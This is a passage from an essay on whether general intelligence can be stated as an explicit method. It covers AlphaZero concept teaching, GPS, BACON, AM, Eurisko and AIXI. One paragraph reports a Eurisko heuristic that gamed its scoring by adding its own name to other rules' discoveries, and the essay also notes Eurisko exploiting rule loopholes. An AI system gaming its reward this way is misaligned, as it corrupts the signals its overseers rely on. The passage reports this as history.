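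- They compared the concept with patterns in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games and of games between human grandmasters. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently accounted for it better, which removed another 27.1 percent of those that were left.

Out of every 1,000 initial concepts, about 17 would survive the last two filters.

Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts. First they tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles for each concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts or told them which puzzles shared one.

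| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for 8, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If the lessons had no effect and each of the 10 changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, 8 or more would be rises about 5 percent of the time.

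The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concepts, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it is less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They did run such a control with the student programs, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

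In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

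Schut and colleagues tried to put this concept into words. It seems to involve using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of one's own pieces, but they admit that this description may be incomplete and that it is hard to say exactly what its examples share. Another study suggests that this difficulty may be common. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify these ideas with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones.

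This experiment distinguishes more clearly than the others between whether a skill can be moved to other hardware and whether it can be written down. Part of a skill probably passed from a machine to a human brain, although nobody could state it as a rule that a player could follow. The researchers had an exact mathematical description of each concept, but the grandmasters couldn't use it and learned from examples instead, as Vassar hoped people would learn from Newton. But the grandmasters already knew a great deal about chess, and the same puzzles would presumably have taught a beginner very little.

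### Habits of mind and heredity

The French mathematician David Bessis thinks courses like these miss the most important part of mathematical ability. In his view, great mathematicians differ from other people largely in what they do inside their heads, and most of these mental habits can be learned. He distinguishes the words on a page from the images and trains of thought they set off, which may continue for days or years. Teachers control the words but can influence the thoughts only indirectly. Bessis believes this is why educational experiments so often have disappointing results.

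Bessis also argues that the right way of thinking can make a seemingly impossible task trivial. Anyone who uses ordinary numerals can see at once that 1,000,000,000 − 1 is 999,999,999, but the calculation would look superhuman to someone who knew only Roman numerals. So a huge difference in performance need not come from an equally large difference in brains. S.F. is a good example, although his technique was much narrower than the habits Bessis has in mind.

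One of Bessis's readers tried to turn such habits into instructions. He wrote moves such as "Compute something" and "Extreme cases" on cards and drew one whenever he was stuck. He thought that deciding what to do was hardest at those moments, and that drawing a card spared him the decision. After some weeks, he said, he took 20 or 30 seconds to notice he was stuck instead of 90, and he could solve problems that had been beyond him. His method is close to Schoenfeld's, but the evidence he gives is one person's account of his own progress.

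Another reader, a professional mathematician, was unconvinced. He worked in the same field as Pierre-Louis Lions, who won the Fields Medal. He could understand Lions's papers and the ideas behind them, but by then Lions would have moved on to ten other projects. He didn't think that working harder or thinking differently would close the gap. Bessis replied that everyone has limits, but that most people can improve much more than they realise.

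Research on heredity provides a more systematic objection. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.85 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, the simplest estimate of how much of the variation in IQ is due to genes is twice the difference, or 60 percent. Twin studies of adults commonly find 60 percent or more, and growing up in the same home seems to explain fairly little. If people mainly picked up good mental habits from their parents, children raised together should resemble each other more than they do.

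Bessis can answer that mental habits are private, so two children in the same home may develop very different ones. But then identical twins should often develop different habits too, and their IQ scores correlate at 0.85. Everything that differs between them, including errors in the tests, therefore accounts for only 15 percent of the variation. Habits that develop independently of both genes and upbringing can explain little of this variation, at least for ordinary differences in IQ.

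Bessis could still be right. Genes might affect mathematical ability partly by making some children more curious or more willing to stay with a confusing problem, and these children would then practise better habits for years. Twin studies would count the whole effect as genetic, even if other children could learn the same habits from a teacher. Heritability also describes the causes of differences under existing conditions and cannot predict what a new kind of teaching would do. Short-sightedness, for example, is strongly heritable, but glasses correct it. Twin studies also include very few people like Newton or Lions, so they provide little direct evidence about what makes someone a great mathematician.

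A more direct test would be to teach these habits to a randomly chosen group of students and compare them years later with others who had equally enthusiastic teachers. Nobody seems to have done this. Researchers have so far found techniques that work well for one kind of task and courses that help moderately with several, but no method that makes people much better at everything.

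## Early programs built on general methods of problem solving

Leibniz hoped to write down a method for reasoning about everything. In notes from 1679 he gave the idea "animal" the number 2 and "rational" the number 3, so "human", which he defined as "rational animal", got 2 × 3, or 6. Since 6 is divisible by 2, all humans are animals, but 2 is not divisible by 6, so not all animals are human. Leibniz thought that a few well-chosen people could finish the system in five years, after which philosophers who disagreed could calculate who was right. The arithmetic was easy, but nobody produced the list of simple ideas it depended on.

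### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on a program with a similar ambition, the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon taught at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held that a program explains a piece of behaviour if its elementary steps generate that behaviour, which is the kind of explanation Komponisto wanted for calculus. They also warned that such a program describes one organism in one class of situations, and that somebody has to modify it when either changes. In GPS they tried to avoid this by separating the method of solving problems from the facts about each problem.

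The method was means-ends analysis, and it takes only a few lines to state:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Choose an operation that tends to reduce differences of that kind.
3. If the operation is possible, carry it out and start again from the new situation.
4. If it isn't possible yet, make it a new goal to bring about the conditions it needs, and work on that goal in the same way.

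*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a short run of the program on a logic problem. Put into words, the task was to turn "The bus is late, and if Ann isn't on it, Bob is" into "Bob or Ann is on it, and the bus is late". The two sentences mean the same thing, but GPS could only get from one to the other by using a fixed list of rules for rewriting expressions.

GPS first found that the parts were in the wrong order, so it swapped them to get "If Ann isn't on it, Bob is, and the bus is late." The first part now had an "if" where the goal had an "or". GPS tried a rule that converts between "or" and "and", but the rule doesn't work on a sentence with "if". GPS would first have had to remove the "if", which was already its goal, so it rejected this subgoal as no easier than the original. It then used a rule that changes "if not A, then B" into "A or B", which gave "Ann or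 Bob is on it, and the bus is late". Swapping the names completed the solution. The run took 16 goals and subgoals, most of which a person would hardly notice.

In a 1969 book about GPS, George Ernst and Newell described eleven kinds of task that the same method worked on, including symbolic integration, parsing simple sentences, and the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. So the method was explicit, and it was general in that the same instructions applied to unrelated subjects. But all these problems were small. GPS never became the basis for solving large ones, and the project ended at about the time the book came out.

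One reason was that the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If ten operations are available at each step and the solution is 20 steps long, there are 10^20 sequences to consider. If means-ends analysis eliminates all but three operations at each step, 3^20 sequences remain, or about 3.5 billion, but ten more steps would multiply that number by 59,049. A general method of choosing steps can slow this growth, but it rarely stops it.

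The other reason was that people had to translate each problem into a form GPS could use. They chose how to describe a situation, which operations to allow, which differences to look for and how to rank them. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If the program ranks the differences by disc size and deals with the largest disc first, the rest is almost automatic. To move the largest of three discs, it must first move the other two out of the way, and to move the middle one it must first move the smallest. This leads directly to the shortest solution, which takes seven moves. Putting the smallest disc first would be hopeless, because that disc has to move every other turn, so the person who ranked the differences had already done much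 of the thinking.

### Programs full of specialised knowledge

Other researchers had more success with programs that contained detailed knowledge of one subject. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes DENDRAL as the first expert system. The geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and others developed it at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses.

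A chemist might look for a ketone, a molecule with a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom (CO) in the middle. A ketone tends to break on one side of the CO or the other. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72 and gives fragments of 43 and 57. These add up to 100, which is 28 more than the mass of the molecule, because both fragments include the CO, which has a mass of 28. So a useful rule, slightly simplified, is to look for two fragments whose masses add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28. Anyone can follow this rule, but it doesn't help with problems about sentences or river crossings.

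DENDRAL reached the level of human experts by combining many such rules with a search through possible structures. Chemists had published lists of the possible structures for certain formulas that they believed were complete, and DENDRAL often found some they had missed. King says its success established that intelligence depends on extensive, carefully organised knowledge of a field as well as on general methods of inference. According to Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics*, by 1982 builders of expert systems attributed the programs' performance to the facts and rules of thumb in them.

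### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon went on looking for general methods, now in science. In the late 1970s his student Pat Langley began a series of programs called BACON, later joined by Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. They named it after the philosopher Francis Bacon, who promised in 1620 that his method of discovery would put all minds nearly on a level. The program looks for laws in tables of numbers, and its central rules are very simple:

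- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every case, report this as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

BACON treats each new ratio or product as another column in the table and applies the same rules to it. The table below shows this for the six planets known in Johannes Kepler's time. D is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the number of years it takes to orbit the Sun.

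| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON calculates the ratio D/P. The ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This product rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P². D³/P² is constant to within a quarter of one percent, and the program reports this as a law. It is Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which he published in 1619 after more than twenty years of looking for order in the planets' orbits.

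The rules don't always determine the next step. For instance, D²/P rises with P, so once it is in the table, the program could also try D²/P², which leads away from the answer. But with only two measured quantities, the program can make few wrong choices. In King's view, BACON mattered because it showed that people can break down part of scientific discovery into explicit operations, at least in restricted subjects.

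Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that this left out the most important part. People turn a mass of confusing information into a few meaningful concepts before they calculate anything, and many AI programs skip this stage because their programmers have already done it by hand. BACON was one of the paper's main examples. Kepler had many kinds of data and ways of interpreting them, whereas BACON was given two neat columns chosen by people who already knew Kepler's law.

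BACON could easily try more columns, since twenty quantities make only 190 pairs. It is harder to see how it could have come up with D, a planet's distance from the Sun. Astronomers can't see this distance; they see a point of light moving against the stars. In the ancient system, with the Earth at the centre, it was not even a natural thing to ask about. Much of the discovery was made before anyone could write down the table, because Kepler's distances depended on Copernicus's theory, Tycho Brahe's observations and Kepler's own long work on the shape of the orbits.

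Simon accepted that BACON modelled only one part of discovery, but he thought the other parts were also ordinary problem solving. In 1990 he and Yulin Qin tested the part BACON did model. They gave 14 university students the planetary data without saying what the numbers were, much as researchers did with language models in 2026. Four found Kepler's law, and Simon and Qin reported that these students searched in ways similar to BACON's. The experiment is good evidence that this step needs no special genius, but it doesn't answer the objection from Chalmers and his colleagues, since the students were given the same two columns of data as BACON. If four ordinary students out of 14 could do in one sitting what took Kepler decades, most of Kepler's difficulty must have been in other parts of the discovery.

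Simon responded by studying how people find new ways to describe a problem. In the same year, he and Craig Kaplan published experiments with a chessboard missing two opposite corners. People had to work out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, could cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone could try arrangements almost endlessly, but the task is impossible because each domino covers one black and one white square, and removing two corners of the same colour leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Kaplan and Simon found that people solved the problem faster when the board drew attention to the two kinds of square, for instance by labelling them "bread" and "butter". They concluded that people search for representations too, and that a good way to do so is to look for something that stays the same in every failed attempt. This advice is explicit and fairly general,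 much like Pólya's heuristics, but somebody still has to notice which of the many unchanging features matters.

### A program that invented concepts

Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford, addressed this difficulty more directly by making up its own concepts. *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1976), from his thesis examination, describes AM as a model of one aspect of elementary mathematical research, the development of new concepts. It had no particular problem to solve. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics. The heuristics proposed small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and AM always worked on the task with the best reasons for doing it. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds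 of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how several of these discoveries came about. AM began with lists but no numbers. It weakened its test for whether two lists were equal and got a test for whether they were the same size. One of its heuristics then searched for a way to change lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. The solution was to replace every item with the same symbol, T, so that (a, b) and (x, y) both become (T, T). After this change, lists differ only in how many items they have, so (T, T, T) can serve as the number 3. Joining lists then works as addition, since (T, T, T) joined to (T, T) gives five Ts.

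Another heuristic was to define the overlap as a new concept when some members of one class also belonged to a second class. The divisors of some numbers form a pair, as 1 and 7 do for 7, and AM defined the class of such numbers, which are the primes. A third heuristic was to try an operation on only an interesting subset of its usual inputs. AM restricted addition to primes, and the results led it to propose that every even number is a sum of primes. Christian Goldbach had proposed essentially the same conjecture in a letter of 1742.

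This is the closest that any of these early programs came to Newton's work on the binomial series. He too generalised from familiar cases and tested the results. But AM needed a human to recognise its results. Lenat named the lists of Ts "Numbers", and Haase points out that the program had no concept of the classes those lists represented. The heuristic that produced them could only recognise a few simple changes to lists, so it couldn't work on its own output, and AM used it only once.

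### Why AM stalled

After its early successes, AM produced fewer and fewer interesting concepts. Lenat at first thought it had run out of suitable heuristics, since rules for thinking about sets are not much help with prime numbers. In 1976 he began a second program, Eurisko, which was meant to discover new heuristics in the same way AM had discovered numbers. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the new heuristics were terrible time after time.

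The failure led Lenat to a different explanation of why AM had worked, which he and Brown developed further in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. It defined a "set of sets", for example, roughly as a set whose members are all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible mathematical idea. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so small random changes to short Lisp programs often produce good mathematics. Lenat wrote that AM was really exploring small pieces of Lisp rather than mathematical concepts, and that seen this way its success looked "much more like a fluke".

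As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a small change to a half-page program usually breaks it. The problem was worse for heuristics, because the "if" or "then" part of a single rule could fill more than a page. Over about six years, Lenat divided each of these long pieces of code into dozens of smaller entries, each with a narrow purpose, such as what to print at the end. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple changes began to produce useful heuristics again.

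Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fight each other's fleets. Each ship had about 50 features, most with around ten options, so there were roughly 10^50 possible ships. Eurisko simulated battles for some 1,300 hours, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules. Most players entered about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The others included a tiny, unarmoured ship so agile that ordinary enemy ships could not hit it. In a typical exchange of fire, Eurisko's fleet lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left 81 against 15. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, though nobody connected with the program had ever played the game, and won again in 1982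 after the organisers had changed the rules.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat admitted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design.

Lenat also went through the results every 12 hours or so, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first victory and the program 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone. Some of the bad heuristics were hard to spot. Lenat eventually found that one had quickly earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture.

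Eurisko also contained both general and specialised methods, so the two could be compared fairly directly. At the top of its hierarchy of heuristics were five "weak methods" that apply to almost any problem, such as generating candidates and testing them, or making whatever small change improves the result. These methods were fully explicit, but few of them ever produced anything useful, and it was usually quicker for people to give the program a specific heuristic for each new situation. Broader rules were not always worse, though. In mathematics, 50 new heuristics covered most of what AM's 243 had done, and Eurisko duplicated many of AM's results with them. But it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

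Lenat later changed his explanation again. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum wrote that the real obstacle was that a machine needed a huge amount of common knowledge to start with. By then Lenat was leading Cyc, a project that occupied him for most of the rest of his career. Its aim was to write down that knowledge by hand, one fact at a time, which was almost the opposite of writing down a single technique.

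Other researchers doubted that anyone knew why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, noted that Lenat had credited AM's results to its heuristics and blamed its limits on a lack of new ones, then turned to representation and finally to common knowledge for an explanation. Dietterich added that nobody had properly tested any of these explanations. He suspected that the operations AM used to make new concepts would have led to interesting mathematics almost whatever guided them, in which case the heuristics, the part of AM that looked most like mathematical judgement, contributed little to its results. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had applied a set of such operations by brute force, without heuristics, and had found addition, multiplication, square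 roots and logarithms.

In an earlier paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) agreed that an exhaustive search would have reached some of these results, since multiplication was only one step from AM's starting point and divisors only five. But he argued that such a search would not have marked them as interesting. AM could pick out the primes because it had already defined numbers and divisors, and each new concept changed what it could look for next. Dietterich's test and Haase's argument are about different abilities, and a mathematician needs both, since a list of every possible concept is not much use to someone who can't tell which are worth studying.

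Komponisto hoped that an explicit statement of Newton's technique would explain how anybody could have invented calculus. AM was a complete set of instructions that a machine could follow, yet experts disagreed for more than a decade about which parts mattered, partly because other researchers had to rely on Lenat's descriptions of it. The source code of both programs turned up in a public archive only in November 2023, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, explains how to run that program on a modern computer. Anybody with enough patience could now investigate Dietterich's question about the heuristics by switching them off.

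## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: a formula for general intelligence

GPS, BACON and AM all relied on people to choose the facts or concepts they started from. In theory, a method can do without this help by considering every possible explanation of what it observes. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out such a rule for prediction in the 1960s. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, extended it to action. Both formulas fit on one line, and they are the strongest case that a single general technique can be stated exactly.

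### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's rule works on any data that someone can write as a string of 0s and 1s, including text, pictures and measurements. It predicts the next digit like this:

1. Take every possible computer program in some fixed language, with each program written as a string of bits.
2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the data so far.
3. Give each of these a weight of 2^(−l), where l is its length in bits.
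4. The probability that the next digit is 0 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs whose next digit is 0.

Suppose the data so far are 010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 20-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the shorter program counts 1,024 times as much. If no other programs fit the data, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 percent. If the next digit turned out to be 1, the shorter program would no longer fit the data, and all further predictions would come from the longer one.

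Each program's weight is the probability of producing it by flipping a coin for every bit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the rule as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest.

If some 100-bit program generates the data, a predictor using this rule that always guesses the digit with more weight behind it will make at most 100 mistakes, however long the data continue. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, because the language is set up so that no program is the beginning of another. After each wrong guess, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that have just failed, so the total falls by at least half. After 101 mistakes, it would be at most 2^(−101). But the program that generates the data never fails and has a weight of 2^(−100), so the predictor can't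 make a 101st mistake.

The digits of π look patternless, for example, but a fairly short program can calculate them, so the rule would soon predict them almost perfectly. Solomonoff also proved that, for random processes, the rule's predictions converge on the true probabilities if a program can calculate those probabilities.

### From prediction to action

Hutter's agent, AIXI, treats each program as a possible world. The agent acts, and the world responds with an observation and a reward, which is just a number. AIXI keeps the worlds that agree with everything that has happened so far and chooses the policy p (a complete rule for how to act) that maximises

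Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

Here q runs over the remaining worlds, ℓ(q) is the length of world q in bits, and V(p, q) is the total future reward that policy p would earn in that world. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, sees what happens, and repeats the calculation.

For example, suppose there are two buttons and two remaining possible worlds, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter world has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 percent. The left button gives a reward of 1 in both worlds. The right button gives nothing in the shorter world and 3 in the longer one. If AIXI can press only once, it presses left, since the right button gives 0.6 on average. If it has ten presses, it tries the right button first. In the shorter world it then switches to the left button and gets a total of 9, and in the longer one it stays with the right button and gets 30, for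 an average of 13.2. Pressing left every time would give 10. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because maximizing expected total reward already leads it to explore when the information is likely to gain more reward than exploring loses.

As *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states, Hutter's theory proves that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. Those worlds include ones with other people in them, provided that a program could simulate the people. The result is unsurprising, because AIXI is defined to maximise that average. In a particular world, AIXI may do worse than an agent that happened to start with the right beliefs, as it does when it wastes a press on the right button.

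AIXI has no equivalent of Solomonoff's limit on mistakes, because a single action can lose the chance of reward for good. If one door leads to reward forever, the other leads to nothing forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, no method can guarantee a good result. AIXI also learns to predict only the results of actions it takes, and may remain wrong about those it never tries.

Even so, AIXI is much closer than GPS to what komponisto had in mind, because its instructions are complete and are the same for calculus, chess and running the Royal Mint.

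### The cost of considering everything

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's rule exactly, because the second step requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general procedure can determine whether they ever will. A computer can approach the right answer by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close its estimates are.

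Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even this kind of endless approximation doesn't work for AIXI. One reason is that choosing AIXI's action may require determining whether two actions are exactly equally good, which no finite amount of calculation can settle. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and they showed that a computer can approximate such an agent in the limit.

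Hutter also designed a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each one t steps of computing time per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. AIXItl accepts only programs for which it has found a proof that these estimates are never too high, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter compares the basic idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. He proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the same limits that has such a proof.

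AIXItl's computing time for each action is proportional to t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs to run. A machine that ran 10^18 of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Yet 100 bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text. Ten more bits would raise the time to 41 million years. Before its first action, AIXItl must also check every possible proof up to some chosen length, which Hutter expects to take much longer than choosing the actions.

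Codebreaking shows how the theory ignores computing time. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. A short program can decrypt the message by finding the primes, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn how. But if the number is large enough, the program would take far too long to be practical. Hutter says he could make the theory elegant only by separating how much data an agent needs from how much computing it needs. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead studies agents that can do only a limited amount of work, which includes reading observations, updating beliefs and deciding what to calculate.

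### A working approximation and newer research

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described the first practical approximation of AIXI. It replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of predictors that look only at the most recent part of the agent's history, typically 96 bits. More complicated predictors still receive less weight. Before each action, the agent samples 250 to 25,000 possible futures, depending on the game, instead of examining all of them.

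Nobody told the agent the rules of the games it played. In one of them, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, +10 for finding the gold, and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. After listening once, opening the door more likely to hide the gold has an expected reward of −6.5. If listening again gives the same answer, the expected reward rises to about +6.7. The agent learned to play this game and seven others almost perfectly. The table gives the experience and thinking time it needed for four of them.

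| Game | Actions before near-perfect play | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever was in a straight line from it. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless.

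One learning method worked on games with little in common, which was real generality on a very small scale. But Veness and colleagues chose different settings for each game, such as how far to look ahead, and had to add random exploration because the agent could not plan far enough to explore properly. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) makes it easier to give the agent background knowledge, which is useful but moves away from a method that needs none.

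Recent theoretical work has mostly changed the definition of the ideal agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about. AIXI has difficulty with this because it considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI or another agent like it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts how much reward each action will bring, without first modelling the whole world.

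Other researchers connect the theory with language models, programs trained to predict text. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the connection in its title. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, argue that a model that predicts a huge and varied collection of text well has in effect found a way to compress it, much as a short program compresses the data it prints. Adding planning to such a predictor gives a system with the same two parts as AIXI. But they call these arguments incomplete and acknowledge that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build an engine. So the success of language models is at most indirect support for Hutter's formula.

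### Whether the world is regular enough

The "no free lunch" theorems apply to Solomonoff's rule too, so its average performance over all possible problems is no better than any other method's. The usual reply is that real problems are not typical of all possible ones.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this answer more precise. Almost all possible data are patternless. At most about one in 500 strings of a given length has a description even ten bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real-world data, however, usually compress very well.

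Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different subjects share the same kind of regularity. They took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise images. The tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still learned to predict new cases. The networks' built-in preference for simple patterns was useful far outside image recognition. Goldblum and colleagues point out that AI research has moved in the same direction, as one type of network has replaced many specialised programs for images and language.

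*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that Solomonoff's rule assumes only that there is some structure, without specifying which. This seems a good answer to anyone who objects that assuming a regular world is just another kind of specialisation, since a method that works in every world where learning is possible is general enough for komponisto's purposes.

But a regular world may still have no single *efficient* method. A commenter under *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* imagined searching for high ground on an almost featureless plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes. The landscape has plenty of structure, but the searcher has to find and deal with each spike separately. So the theorems don't refute the compact hypothesis, but the regularity of the world isn't enough to establish it.

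### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, but this has only a limited effect on prediction. If a 1,000-bit translator can convert programs from one language to another, then switching languages raises the limit on mistakes by at most 1,000. That may be a lot in practice, but it does not grow with the amount of data being predicted.

The choice of language can be disastrous for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, imagined a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed rule, but never gives reward again once the agent breaks it. They showed how to construct a language in which this world has a very short program and so gets nearly all the weight.

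Suppose an agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the fixed rule gets only every third digit right. Following the rule earns an average of 1/3 per digit, while guessing by coin flip would earn 1/2. If the threatening world has 99 percent of the weight, the expected reward for breaking the rule is at most about 0.01 per digit, so AIXI follows the rule. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because the two worlds look identical to an agent that never breaks the rule. In this example, the biased language needs only about seven extra bits to run any program from the original language.

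The right choice of programming language can make AIXI follow almost any rule, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence and that no nontrivial, objective proof of its optimality remains.

Probably nobody would choose such a perverse language, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. One attempt to rank languages by how easily they can simulate each other failed because no stable ranking exists. Another proposal requires a short translator to and from some standard language, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, somebody then has to choose the standard. Researchers can also make the agent explore more than AIXI would. One such agent eventually does well on average whatever the language, but only by sometimes taking actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

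This objection is more serious for komponisto than the no-free-lunch theorems are. Hutter's formula is explicit, but it leaves out the agent's starting assumptions, which can matter more than the formula when the agent must act before it knows much.

### Short to state, long to run

DragonGod remarks in passing that AIXI has a short description but is not compact, in the sense of being one undivided procedure. AIXI's formula is a sum over every possible program, and almost all of these programs are narrow. If AIXI learned chess, it would rely on the programs that happen to describe chess, and if the game changed, it would rely on others. Following the formula therefore requires the whole collection of programs, even though the formula itself is short.

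AIXI therefore fits both sides of the argument, since it is one brief set of instructions, as komponisto hoped, with the largest possible ensemble inside it. Hutter disagreed in theory with researchers who believe that nobody can condense intelligence into a few formulas, because AIXI is simple and seems to do everything required. But he partly agreed with them in practice, because a usable system would need many special-purpose methods to reduce computation.

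Evolution has in effect carried out an enormous calculation, and Hutter also considered the possibility that some of the results are stored in human genes. If these results guide how people reason, nobody could derive an efficient method from a simple definition of intelligence, because the definition would leave out an important part. Hutter did not claim to know whether this is so.

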